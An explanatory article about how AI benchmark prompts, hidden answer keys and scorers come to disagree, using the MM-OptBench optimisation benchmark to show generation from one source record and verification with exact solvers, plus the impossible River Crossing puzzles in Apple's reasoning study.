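# Building AI benchmarks from one verified source, so that questions and hidden answers stay consistent

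## How benchmark questions and answer keys come to disagree

An AI benchmark is a set of test problems that researchers use to measure and compare what models can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model and use them to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy. The scores are meaningful only if the benchmark marks correct answers as correct, and a surprising number of benchmarks sometimes mark them wrong.

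Each test problem, or item, has three parts. The model-facing input is everything the tested model receives, including the written question and any figures, tables or files. The hidden reference is what the benchmark's makers withhold for marking, such as the correct number, a program that computes it, or a list of constraints that a valid answer must satisfy. The scorer is the program that compares the model's output with the hidden reference.

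Drift occurs when these parts disagree, so that the reference answers a different problem from the one in the prompt. RuleArena Tax, a benchmark in which a model works out a tax bill from the instructions on a form, contains an example. On one line, the model must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. For one taxpayer, the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the correct entry is 0 and the taxpayer owes $703. The program that produced the answer key omits the zero rule, carries −1,090 forward and arrives at a refund of $387, so the scorer marks the correct answer wrong. When Xiao and Cai restored the missing rule in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), 27 of the benchmark's 300 reference answers changed.

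Drift can also let wrong answers through. In a scheduling task from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, the prompt allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the scorer allows up to 24. When Xiao and Cai submitted a schedule with a two-hour gap, the scorer accepted it. Sometimes the question and the reference agree, and the error is only in the scorer. The scorer for a set of tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deletes decimal points before parsing a number, so an answer of $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713 and is marked wrong against a reference of $259,487. Correcting the scorer, without changing the answers or references, raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

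### Where the disagreement comes from

In the most common arrangement, which is also the riskiest, one person writes the question and another writes the answer key or tests for a different purpose. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its prompts from bug reports on the software site GitHub and its tests from the code changes that programmers submitted to fix the bugs. In one task, the programmer's change repaired three separate faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The task remained in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI prepared in 2024 partly because the original tests were often too specific or even unrelated to the issue, according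 to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

A single author can also make a question and its answer key disagree by leaving an assumption unstated. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, asks the model to run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let a program control its keyboard. Many set-ups would satisfy the request, but the test looks for a control channel at one exact file path, which the prompt does not give. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and argues that experts are especially prone to such omissions because they take so much context for granted.

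Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened while they were building *CodeAssay*, a benchmark of Python programming tasks. Before its release, an author who had not written the tasks checked each one for behaviour that the description did not mention, and tried to build inputs that would break the tests. In 28 of the first 138 candidate tasks, or 20%, the tests required behaviour that the description never stated. A separate count from the same review found seven reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests. The team then repaired the faulty tasks and dropped three that it could not repair, so 20% is the rate of this mistake in careful authors' first drafts, not in the published benchmark.

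A consistent item can also become inconsistent when someone edits one part and leaves the rest. The makers of the LegalBench tax questions cut the original statute down to short excerpts but kept the original answers, and Xiao and Cai found a question whose excerpt no longer contains the tax rates needed to answer it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how models had replied. After each revision, the contributor has to work out the answer again. Some edits never reach the scorer. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports experiments that altered the items of existing benchmarks to see whether scores would change. For one benchmark, five of the six kinds of alteration changed the question field, while the scorer read only the answer choices. Documentation can also disagree with code. *Benchmark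 Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) notes that CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark, has one prompt in its user instructions and a different one in its evaluation program.

Finally, because good labels are expensive, new benchmarks often reuse the questions and answers of old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks to look for items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. They traced some of the bad labels to older datasets such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The errors had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes into many variants of the same question, and correcting the original dataset does not correct the copies.

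### How common the faults are

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the problem across the field with Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent they presented in May 2026. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks came from the score tables that five AI developers had published with new models, and the rest from papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each task, the agent read the prompt, the reference answer and whatever scoring code it could find, without seeing any model attempt the task.

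Its instructions were to consider whether most of five competent developers, given only the prompt, would produce something that passes the tests. An issue was minor if a capable reader could work out what the tests required with some digging. It was major if no amount of expertise would be enough, or if the tests checked for something other than what the prompt specified. By this standard, 8,819 tasks (25.7%) had at least one major issue, and a further 15.1% had only minor ones.

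| Domain | Tasks audited | Share with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Individual benchmarks vary widely around these averages. The agent flagged 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, a safety benchmark, and found no major issue in any of the 114 tasks it read from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a fault, the most likely cause is one design error repeated throughout. A few such benchmarks can shift the average for a whole domain.

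Wang and colleagues sorted the issues by where they arise. In an instruction issue, the prompt omits or obscures information needed for the task. For example, it may ask for sorted records when the test accepts only descending order by a second key that the prompt never names. In an environment issue, the computer on which the model works lacks something the prompt assumes, such as the version-control program git. In an evaluation issue, the reference answer is wrong or the tests accept too much or too little. Instruction issues make up 65% of the major issues in mathematics and 69% of the issues in science, where marking is usually a plain comparison with a known answer. Evaluation issues are the most common type in safety (51%) and retrieval (57%), where marking often relies on rubrics or another model's judgement. Environment issues are rare in plain question-and-answer tests and more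 common where a model has to operate software.

These findings all come from an AI auditor, and people have checked only a small part of them. Human reviewers examined 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks, and judged 73% of them correct, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. Wang and colleagues also compared the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. The auditor had found 14 of the 21 repaired issues (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. Its recall was probably lower in the survey of 168 benchmarks, where it did not have the records of models attempting the tasks that it could read in this test.

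Two investigations by OpenAI found more faulty coding tasks than the survey's AI auditor did. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The AI auditor, working from the files alone, had marked 21 of the 500 tasks, about 4%, as having a major issue and another 36 as having a minor one. For SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, while the AI auditor put 85 of 731, or 12%, in its major category. The teams may have defined a serious fault differently, but the survey's figure for coding looks too low. The survey's false alarms have the opposite effect, raising its count of faulty tasks. One task in four is a rough estimate for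 the field, and the available checks give no strong reason to think it is exaggerated.

The auditor looked for gaps between what a prompt asks and what the tests check, which is close to the definition of drift. But its count also includes missing software and wrong answers, so it is not an estimate of drift alone.

Faulty items do not always distort a comparison between models. *From Small to Large* (2026) used AI to audit 612 answer keys in a medical benchmark and set aside 125 questions, some because the key was out of date. Every model's accuracy then rose by two to three points, and the ranking of the twelve models barely changed. Faults in CodeAssay's tests had a larger effect. Siddeeq and colleagues re-marked 1,890 model-written programs with the repaired tests, and the result changed for 170 of them, or 9.0%. Their results show that a stable average is poor evidence that the marking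 is sound. The overall success rate hardly moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because 87 programs went from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail, but the gap between the best and the worst model doubled from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

### One record for both sides

Benchmark makers can search for such faults and repair them one by one, but each repair is another edit to one part of an item. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes using language models to rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more writing flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

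The alternative is to stop writing the parts separately. A program called the generator first creates a source record, a piece of structured data that describes one problem completely. Call it r. A renderer T turns the record into the prompt x, and a solver V computes the reference answer y from the same record:

x = T(r)  and  y = V(r)

This notation adapts that of *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses θ for the record and reserves r for the source of random numbers from which the generator draws it. Take one of the paper's examples, in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? The record holds two names and two numbers, n = 5 and k = 2. The renderer puts them into a sentence, and the solver checks that k is positive and smaller than n, then returns n − k = 3. To make Alice start with 9 apples, someone changes n in the record and reruns both programs, which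 gives a question about 9 apples and an answer of 7. If the question and key were written separately, that person would have to change both, and the item would drift if the key stayed at 3.

The same arrangement works for problems that nobody could solve at a glance. *MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for optimisation problems posed in text and pictures, and calls it single-source alignment.

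In *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas popularised the maxim "Don't Repeat Yourself". Thomas explained in an interview with Venners (2003), *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle*, that they meant every piece of knowledge in a system, including its test plans and documentation, should have "one authoritative, unambiguous representation". People often read the maxim more narrowly, as advice against copying code. Thomas said that if there are two or three representations, they will most likely disagree at some point. Where a fact must appear in several forms, a program should generate all of them from the authoritative one.

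Database designers had reached much the same rule earlier. Kent (1983), in *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory*, considers an inventory in which every entry for a part also gives the address of the warehouse that holds it. If the warehouse moves, someone has to correct every entry. IBM's *Normalization in database design* uses the same example and points out that the entries may come to show different addresses for one warehouse. Kent's remedy is a second table that lists each warehouse once, with its address. Like the address in the original inventory, the zero rule in RuleArena Tax had to be recorded in more than one place. It appeared in the form's instructions and in a program that analyses individual rules, but was missing from the program that computed the final answers.

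If a fact is stored once and is wrong, the error spreads to everything that uses it. Venners recalled writing a code generator that produced flawless code once he had fixed its bugs; before then, it had presumably copied them into everything it generated. There is already a small example in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with questions about images. One question, about the kind of place for which an artist made a certain work, appears in three formats that share one answer key. The keyed answer is a royal palace, which is wrong in all three formats, because the picture is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, painted for a convent in Florence.

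The equations guarantee that x and y come from the same r, but showing that T asks for the quantity V computes takes further work. They also leave open what happens to an item, and to the thousands of others from the same generator, when r, T or V is wrong.

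## One record, two sides: an item built step by step

MM-OptBench is a useful benchmark to follow from start to finish because Li and colleagues describe every step between an empty record and a finished item. It appeared in May 2026 and consists of 780 optimisation problems, where the goal is to find the best of many permitted plans, such as the cheapest way to ship goods or the shortest timetable for a set of machines. The tested model receives a short text and one or more pictures, and has to express the problem in mathematics and write a program that solves it. The scorer runs that program and compares the result with the stored optimum.

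Earlier benchmarks of this kind had poor answer keys. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in at least 26.4% of the items in NL4Opt, the first of these benchmarks, and in 54% of those in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial cases. *OptiMind* (2025) puts the figure for IndustryOR at 50% and lists missing data and unsolvable problems among the faults.

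The order of work may be part of the trouble. The survey describes datasets whose makers start with a problem in words and have a language model write the matching mathematics, a step that becomes more error-prone as the problems grow. Other makers start with the mathematics and have a language model put it into words. This ensures that the problem has a solution, but the words may still not match the mathematics. Li and colleagues start with a structured record and generate both the words and the mathematics from it.

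### A network with three nodes

Minimum-cost flow is one of MM-OptBench's 26 subcategories. Google's *Minimum Cost Flows* describes the task as moving material through a network from supply nodes to demand nodes at the lowest total cost. Each connection, or arc, has a capacity (the most it can carry) and a cost per unit carried.

Take a network in which node A supplies 4 units, node C needs 4, and node B only passes material on. It has three arcs:

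| Arc | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 1 |
| B to C | 3 | 1 |
| A to C | 4 | 3 |

The route through B costs 2 per unit but can carry only 3 units. The direct route costs 3 per unit and can carry all 4. If f units go through B, the other 4 − f go direct, and the total cost is

2f + 3(4 − f) = 12 − f.

Each unit sent through B saves 1, so the best plan sends as many that way as the capacities allow, which is 3. The remaining unit goes direct, for a total of 9.

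The source record consists of the three supplies and demands (4, 0 and −4) and the table of arcs. The network is smaller than any in MM-OptBench, whose minimum-cost-flow items have at least 6 nodes and 7 arcs, but a generator could build an item from it in the same eight stages.

### From guidelines to a finished item

In stage 1, optimisation specialists write guidelines for each subcategory, drawing on textbooks, university courses, public problem libraries and open-source code. The guidelines set the permitted sizes at each difficulty level, the structural patterns, the kind of picture, and the limits that keep the picture readable. The team also rejects a type of problem at this stage if an exact solver cannot certify its answers, if it has no natural picture, or if it repeats another type under a different name. Li and colleagues borrowed only structures from the libraries, not the problems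 themselves, so every item comes from their own generators.

The generator then samples the structure of one candidate (stage 2). For a flow network, it lays out the nodes in layers so that every supply node has a route towards the demand. It then adds arcs that skip a layer or link separate routes, according to the difficulty level. The output is a network without numbers, which in the example would be three nodes and three arrows, one of which bypasses B. The generator discards networks that are disconnected or too dense, and layouts in which crossing arrows would be hard to tell apart.

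Stage 3 completes the source record by filling in the numbers, which for a flow network are the supplies, demands, capacities and costs. Total supply must equal total demand, and the capacities must allow at least one workable plan. The generator also rejects candidates in which one route is better than all the others or the costs hardly affect the choice. In the three-node network, the capacities of 3 prevent one route from taking everything. If both arcs through B could carry 4 units, the whole shipment would go that way and the direct arc would be irrelevant.

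Before running a solver on the record, the team checks that it describes a sensible problem of the intended type (stage 4). A production-planning record fails if the factory's capacity up to some date cannot cover the demand up to that date. A scheduling record fails if the jobs rarely compete for the same machine. Experts review the record with help from language models, which look for missing relations and for numbers attached to the wrong part of the problem. When a model flags something, either an expert rules on it or the team discards the record and generates another. This is the only construction step in which Li and colleagues describe using language models.

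Records that pass go to an exact solver (stage 5), which returns the optimum and a plan that achieves it. In the example, the optimum is 9, and the plan sends 3 units from A to B, 3 from B to C and 1 from A to C. The team keeps a candidate only if the solver proves the plan optimal within a time limit and the plan passes further checks for that type of problem. In a flow network, everything that enters an intermediate node must leave it, no arc may exceed its capacity, and the plan must meet every supply and demand. The team also rejects solvable candidates that are too easy, such as a problem about where to open warehouses if the best plan opens all of them.

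The generator writes the task text and the reference files only after the solver has accepted the record (stage 6). The reference files include the mathematical formulation and a program that solves the problem. The generator combines the data in the record with wording and code that people designed in advance for each subcategory. Later checks reject any candidate whose package lacks a file or whose files disagree with the solver's results.

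In stage 7, the renderer draws the picture from the same parameters that the solver used. The team rejects any picture that has unreadable labels, shows values that differ from the record, or contains any trace of the solution. For example, a network diagram may show capacities and costs, but not how much the best plan sends along each arc. Programs make some of these checks, but people also review the pictures because a program cannot reliably judge whether a crowded diagram is legible.

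In stage 8, the team does a final check of the complete package to confirm that the item still fits its difficulty level, that it differs enough from the others, and that all its files agree. If the item fails, the generator produces a new candidate. This continues until each of the 26 subcategories has ten items at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 780. When reviewers keep finding the same weakness, the team changes the generator's rules and regenerates the affected items.

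The order of the stages also removes one source of drift. The generator makes prompts and pictures only after the first five stages, so if the team discards or changes a record before then, no outdated prompt or picture is left behind.

### What the model sees and what it does not

Each finished item is a folder of files. The tested model receives the task text and the pictures, and the benchmark withholds the rest.

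| File | Seen by the model? | Contents | In the three-node item |
|---|---|---|---|
| task_input.txt | Yes | The task, its rules and the required output | How to read the labels, and a request for a mathematical model and code |
| visual_0.png, sometimes also visual_1.png | Yes | The data, drawn as a network, map, chart or table | Three labelled nodes and three arrows marked (3, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 3) |
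| generate_visual.py | No | The script that draws the picture | Code that draws the network |
| canonical_specification.txt | No | The whole problem in words, for human auditors | Every supply, capacity and cost, with the goal |
| instance_data.json | No | The problem's data in a form that programs can read | The supplies and demands, and the table of arcs |
| math_model.md | No | The unknowns, constraints and objective | The formulation below |
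| solver_ref.py | No | A program that reads the data and solves the problem | A minimum-cost-flow solver |
| solution_ref.json | No | The optimum and a plan that achieves it | 9, with flows of 3, 3 and 1 |
| meta.json | No | Information about how the item came about | Difficulty level, random seed, solver details and a checksum for the picture |

The random seed is the number that fixes the generator's random choices, so the same item can be produced again. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes.

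For the three-node network, the formulation has one unknown for each arc, the flow it carries:

minimise f(AB) + f(BC) + 3 f(AC)

subject to

f(AB) + f(AC) = 4  (A sends out its 4 units)

f(BC) − f(AB) = 0  (B passes on what it receives)

f(BC) + f(AC) = 4  (C receives its 4 units)

0 ≤ f(AB) ≤ 3, 0 ≤ f(BC) ≤ 3, 0 ≤ f(AC) ≤ 4.

A model can pass with a formulation that differs from the stored one, because the scorer only runs the model's code and checks the resulting value.

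The benchmark withholds instance_data.json because reading the data correctly is part of the test, though a careful reader could work out almost everything in the file from the text and the picture. The files that would give the answer away are the formulation, the solver and the solution.

The text and the picture each contain part of the problem. In Li and colleagues' minimum-cost-flow example, the text defines node labels as supplies or demands and arc labels as capacity and cost, but it contains no numbers, so the model has to take them all from the picture. Other subcategories put more information in the text. In a power-station example, the text gives the operating rules and states that all three generators are off at the start, while the pictures give the costs, the demand in each period and each generator's output range.

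The printed minimum-cost-flow text also omits the goal of minimizing total cost from its request for "the mathematical transportation-flow model." Most readers who know the subject would infer this goal from the cost labels, and the warehouse problem's text does state its objective. But unstated assumptions like this cause trouble in hand-written benchmarks. A common record cannot prevent this, because the omission is in the fixed wording rather than the data and would recur in every item that used that wording.

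### Difficulty from structure

MM-OptBench sets difficulty mainly by the structure of the problem, because larger numbers can make an item look harder without making it harder for a model to formulate. If every cost in the three-node item were multiplied by 1,000, the optimum would become 9,000, but there would still be two routes, three unknowns and the same constraints.

In minimum-cost flow, the networks grow from 6 nodes and 7 arcs to 20 nodes and 52 arcs. The larger networks have more shortcuts and more links between routes, so a choice in one place affects what is possible elsewhere. In the warehouse problem, an easy item may have 4 possible sites and 5 customers, with no limit on how much each site can handle. A harder one may have 8 sites and 17 customers, with a limit on each site, which adds a type of constraint to the model. Scheduling items range from 3 jobs on 3 machines to 10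 jobs on 6 or 8 machines, some of which become bottlenecks.

The solver helps confirm some of these levels. In graph colouring, the task is to colour each point in a network so that no two connected points match, using as few colours as possible. The generator targets a particular minimum number of colours, but sometimes the team can confirm that number only by running the solver. One medium item has 15 points and 51 connections, about half of all possible pairs, and the solver confirmed that it needs 5 colours. If the number had fallen outside the intended range, the team would have discarded the graph.

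Li and colleagues also record the size of each formulation, meaning the number of unknowns plus the number of constraints. Size ranges from 12 to 7,464, with a median of 160, but it does not determine the difficulty level by itself. The levels apply within a subcategory, so a hard colouring problem and a hard delivery-route problem may not be equally hard. Solving time is not a reliable guide either, since the item that took the reference solver longest, at 344 seconds, is a scheduling problem of medium difficulty.

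The difficulty levels predict how well models perform. On average, six general-purpose models solved 43.4% of the easy items, 30.2% of the medium ones and 15.9% of the hard ones on the first attempt. However, harder items often have more crowded pictures as well as more complicated mathematics, so the decline could come from trouble reading the pictures, trouble with modelling, or both.

### Changing the figure, the record or the solver

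Suppose someone edits the picture of the three-node network to give the arc from A to B a capacity of 2, but changes no other file. At most 2 units can now go through B, so by the formula above, the cheapest plan sends 2 units on each route and costs 12 − 2 = 10. A model that reads the picture correctly and solves the problem returns 10, but solution_ref.json still contains 9, so the scorer marks the answer wrong. A model that misreads the 2 as a 3 returns 9 and passes.

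The tested model cannot detect this, because the text has no numbers to compare with the picture. *GOBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also starts from one structured graph, from which a program produces a text, a diagram and a solver's reference answer. But its text lists every capacity that appears in the diagram, so that researchers can test a model on the same problem with and without the picture. If someone altered only the diagram, it would contradict the text, and an attentive reader could see that something was wrong, though not which version to trust. MM-OptBench lacks this protection because it leaves the numbers out of its text so that models have to read the picture.

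It has the checksum instead. The edited picture would no longer match the checksum in meta.json, and anyone who recomputed it would discover the change. But a checksum can only reveal changes made after it was stored. If the renderer had drawn a 2 by mistake, the checksum would match the faulty picture.

The safe way to make the change is to set the capacity to 2 in the record and run the later stages again. The renderer draws a 2, the solver returns 10, and the formulation and written specification change too. The checks also run again, so they can catch an edit that makes the problem impossible. For example, if someone reduced the capacity of the direct arc to 0, only 3 of the 4 units could reach C, and the checks would reject the record. The same edit to the picture alone would leave an unsolvable question with a stored answer of 9.

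Regeneration does not help if the solver is wrong. Google's minimum-cost-flow routine takes a list of capacities along with the arcs and their costs. Suppose someone tested a solver template with a very large capacity on every arc and forgot to replace those values with the ones in the record. The solver would send all 4 units through B and report a cost of 12 − 4 = 8, which no permitted plan can achieve. The picture would still show the correct capacities, but a model that correctly answered 9 would be marked wrong because the stored answer is 8. This shared error can occur even though every file comes from the same record, as single-source alignment requires.

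Comparing the files might not expose the mistake. If solver_ref.py comes from the faulty template, running it will produce 8 again. In some of MM-OptBench's scheduling items, this file calls the generator's own solving routine, so running it only repeats the original calculation. The written formulation would reveal the error if it included the capacity limits, but the same code generates both the formulation and the solver, so the limits could be missing from both.

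MM-OptBench should catch this mistake in stage 5, when it compares the flow on each arc with the arc's capacity. The faulty plan puts 4 units on an arc that can carry 3. The check works only if it takes the capacities from the record and not from the solver's own list.

Without such a check, the error could be hard to notice, because the faulty solver often gives the right answer. If both arcs through B could carry 4 units, the true optimum would be 8, and a reviewer who tried the template on that network would find nothing wrong. On the five-node network in Google's guide, the correct minimum is 150, and ignoring capacities gives 130. The edited picture spoiled one item, but the faulty template would give a wrong answer for every network whose capacities rule out the lowest-cost routes.

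## Checking each candidate with an exact solver

MM-OptBench keeps a source record only after an exact solver has solved it. An exact solver either returns a provably correct answer or proves that no answer exists. A route planner, by contrast, can find a good route without proving that it is the shortest. If a benchmark stored that route's length as the optimum, the scorer would mark a model wrong for finding a shorter route.

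### How a solver proves its answer

In optimisation, the proof combines a feasible solution, which is a plan that obeys every constraint, with a bound, which is a value that no feasible plan can beat. If the plan's cost equals the bound, the plan is optimal. In the three-node network, the feasible solution is the plan that costs 9. Every feasible plan costs 12 − f, where f is the flow through B, and f cannot exceed 3, so the bound is also 9.

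Bounds are harder to find when some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to open a warehouse. A common method, branch and bound, starts by pretending that a warehouse can be partly open. This makes the problem easier to solve and cannot raise the minimum cost, so the solution gives a lower bound on the real cost. The solver then picks a warehouse and splits the problem into two branches, one with that warehouse open and one with it closed, and repeats the process in each. It drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best complete plan so far. When no branches remain, the best plan found is optimal.

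For logical constraints, the solver looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that satisfies every rule. If it finds one, anyone can check it. If it finds none, it has to prove that every possible assignment breaks some rule.

MM-OptBench includes a graph-colouring item with 15 points and 51 connections. Its reference value of 5 means that a valid colouring exists with five colours but not with four. The four-colour question can be put in logical form by giving each point four true-or-false variables, one per colour. Fifteen rules require every point to have a colour, and 204 rules (51 connections times four colours) forbid connected points from sharing one. If no assignment satisfies all the rules, four colours are not enough. Sometimes this is easy to see, since five points that are all connected to one another need five colours. But a ring of five points needs three colours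 even though no three of them are all connected, so in general the solver has to work through cases. For these items, Li and colleagues use either the commercial optimiser Gurobi or an exact routine from SciPy, a free scientific library.

For small problems, a simpler kind of proof is to try everything. There are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, ways to colour 15 points with four colours, and a computer can test them all. Doubling the number of points would multiply the work by about a billion. Dynamic programming can handle larger problems by storing the answers to smaller ones and building on them. Li and colleagues use one such method, the Held–Karp algorithm, as a fallback for some of their travelling-salesman items, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For each group of cities and each possible final city in that group, the algorithm stores only the shortest route.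 With 15 cities, this takes roughly 7 million steps, compared with 43.6 billion possible round trips.

### Impossible items, reference answers and second solutions

The solver's most basic use is to find items that have no solution. Most generators discard these items, but *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps them in its dataset, UnsolvableQA, to test whether a model can recognise an impossible problem or will invent an answer. The test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable items, and the method of sorting them depends on the type of problem.

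| Type of problem | Solvable | Unsolvable | How the team made unsolvable items | How it checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game24: combine given numbers to make 24 | 50 | 50 | Drew numbers at random and kept the impossible sets | Tried every expression |
| Routes that visit each point of a network once | 98 | 100 | Removed vital connections or split the network | Logical solver |
| Hitori, a number-grid puzzle | 50 | 50 | Added conflicting constraints | Constraint solver |
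| Mazes | 200 | 194 | Blocked a junction that every route uses | Search of all reachable squares |
| Competition mathematics | 60 | 47 | Had a language model plant a contradiction | Language model and manual review |

Even an exhaustive search can give a wrong verdict if its arithmetic is inexact. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 / (3 − 8/3), but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8/3 and gives a result slightly below 24. A program that tested for exactly 24 would therefore mark the set as impossible. Peng and colleagues avoid this by calculating with exact fractions.

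The mathematics questions have no comparable check. A language model reads each altered problem and looks for a contradiction. If it misses the contradiction, it reads the problem again with the planned contradiction spelled out, which makes it more likely to agree. The team also reviewed the final test set by hand. Gemini 3 recognised 84.1% of all the unsolvable test items but only 21.2% of the mathematical ones. The contradictions in the mathematics questions may be harder to notice, or some of those questions may be solvable after all. For the puzzles, the solver rules out the second explanation unless it is wrong itself.

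If an item has a solution, the same run supplies the hidden reference and usually a witness, which is one valid solution to a problem that may have several. For the colouring item, the witness is a list of 15 colours. Checking it only requires comparing the two colours joined by each of the 51 connections, but confirming that four colours are not enough requires solving the problem again or checking a proof. Exact solving for all 780 items in MM-OptBench took about 0.6 hours of processor time, or less than three seconds per item on average.

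A generator may also need to know whether the witness is the only solution. If the scorer compares a model's output with one stored solution, a second valid solution would count as a mistake. To test for one, the generator adds a rule that forbids the solution it has found and runs the solver again. Suppose the first run returns x₁ = true, x₂ = false and x₃ = true. The new rule is

(not x₁) or x₂ or (not x₃),

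which requires at least one of the three values to change. If the solver finds another solution, the item is ambiguous. If it proves that none exists, the solution is unique. Peng and colleagues' solvable Hitori puzzles, for example, have exactly one solution each.

In an optimisation problem, the second run also has to hold the cost at the optimum, because a more expensive plan would not be a second correct answer. The three-node network passes this test, since only f = 3 gives the optimal cost of 9. If the direct route cost 2 per unit instead of 3, every permitted split would cost 8, so "What is the lowest cost?" would still have a unique answer but "Which plan achieves it?" would have more than one.

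The generator's designers also have to decide what counts as a different solution. In any colouring that uses all five colours, swapping the colours gives 120 versions of the same grouping. A test that forbids only the exact colouring already found will therefore always find another solution. The test has to forbid all 120 versions to show whether the points can be grouped in another way.

### Six pairs and a three-seat boat

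In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and reported that accuracy collapsed to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the study, and some readers took it as proof that such models cannot reason.

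In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, a number of actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. On either bank and in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat cannot cross empty. The model returns a list of boatloads, and a simulator checks every move. The simulator can confirm that a proposed solution works, but it cannot determine whether a puzzle has one. If a puzzle is impossible, every answer is marked wrong, including the correct answer that it has no solution.

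Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution, and counted the models' results on them as failures. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he quotes no such response in his discussion of River Crossing.

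The comment is correct about the boat, although it is an odd document to rely on. According to a footnote, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did enough of the work to deserve first authorship, though Lawsen noticed the River Crossing mistake. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors and not a serious rebuttal. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the rule for the boat in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. A boat with two seats can carry at most three pairs across, a boat with three seats can carry at most five, and a boat with four or more seats can carry any number.

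A short program could have found the problem before any model was tested on the puzzles. Each person and the boat must be on one of two banks, so n pairs have at most 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For six pairs, that is 8,192. The program starts with everyone on the left bank, lists every safe arrangement that one crossing can reach, and repeats this from each new arrangement. If it runs out of new arrangements before everyone is on the right bank, the puzzle is impossible. A three-seat boat can carry at most 298 different groups from 12 people, so the program would check fewer than 2.5 million crossings.

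Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on boats with two to four seats and on groups of 2 to 100 pairs, with ten attempts at each combination. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, the largest group that a three-seat boat can get across the river. More pairs did not necessarily make the puzzle harder, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The paper's discussion wrongly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat as having "a broader solution space", although by the paper's own rule they have no solutions.

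Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to limit the River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but they do not say outright that the three-seat versions were impossible. They argue that their main finding still holds because most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

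The revised paper is also unclear about the boat's capacity. The main text gives it as two for two or three pairs and three for larger groups, but the appendix says it is "typically" set this way. The prompt template has a blank for the number of seats, so each model received a specific number. Both critiques assume three seats for all the large puzzles, and the reply does not dispute this. A published source record listing the number of pairs and seats for each item would show which capacity was used.

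The reply is right that impossible puzzles cannot explain the failures at three pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the two-seat puzzles easily with nearly the same prompts, so the early collapse seems to be a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general. The results for six or more pairs in a three-seat boat are no evidence about any model's ability to solve the puzzle.

### Tolerances and time limits

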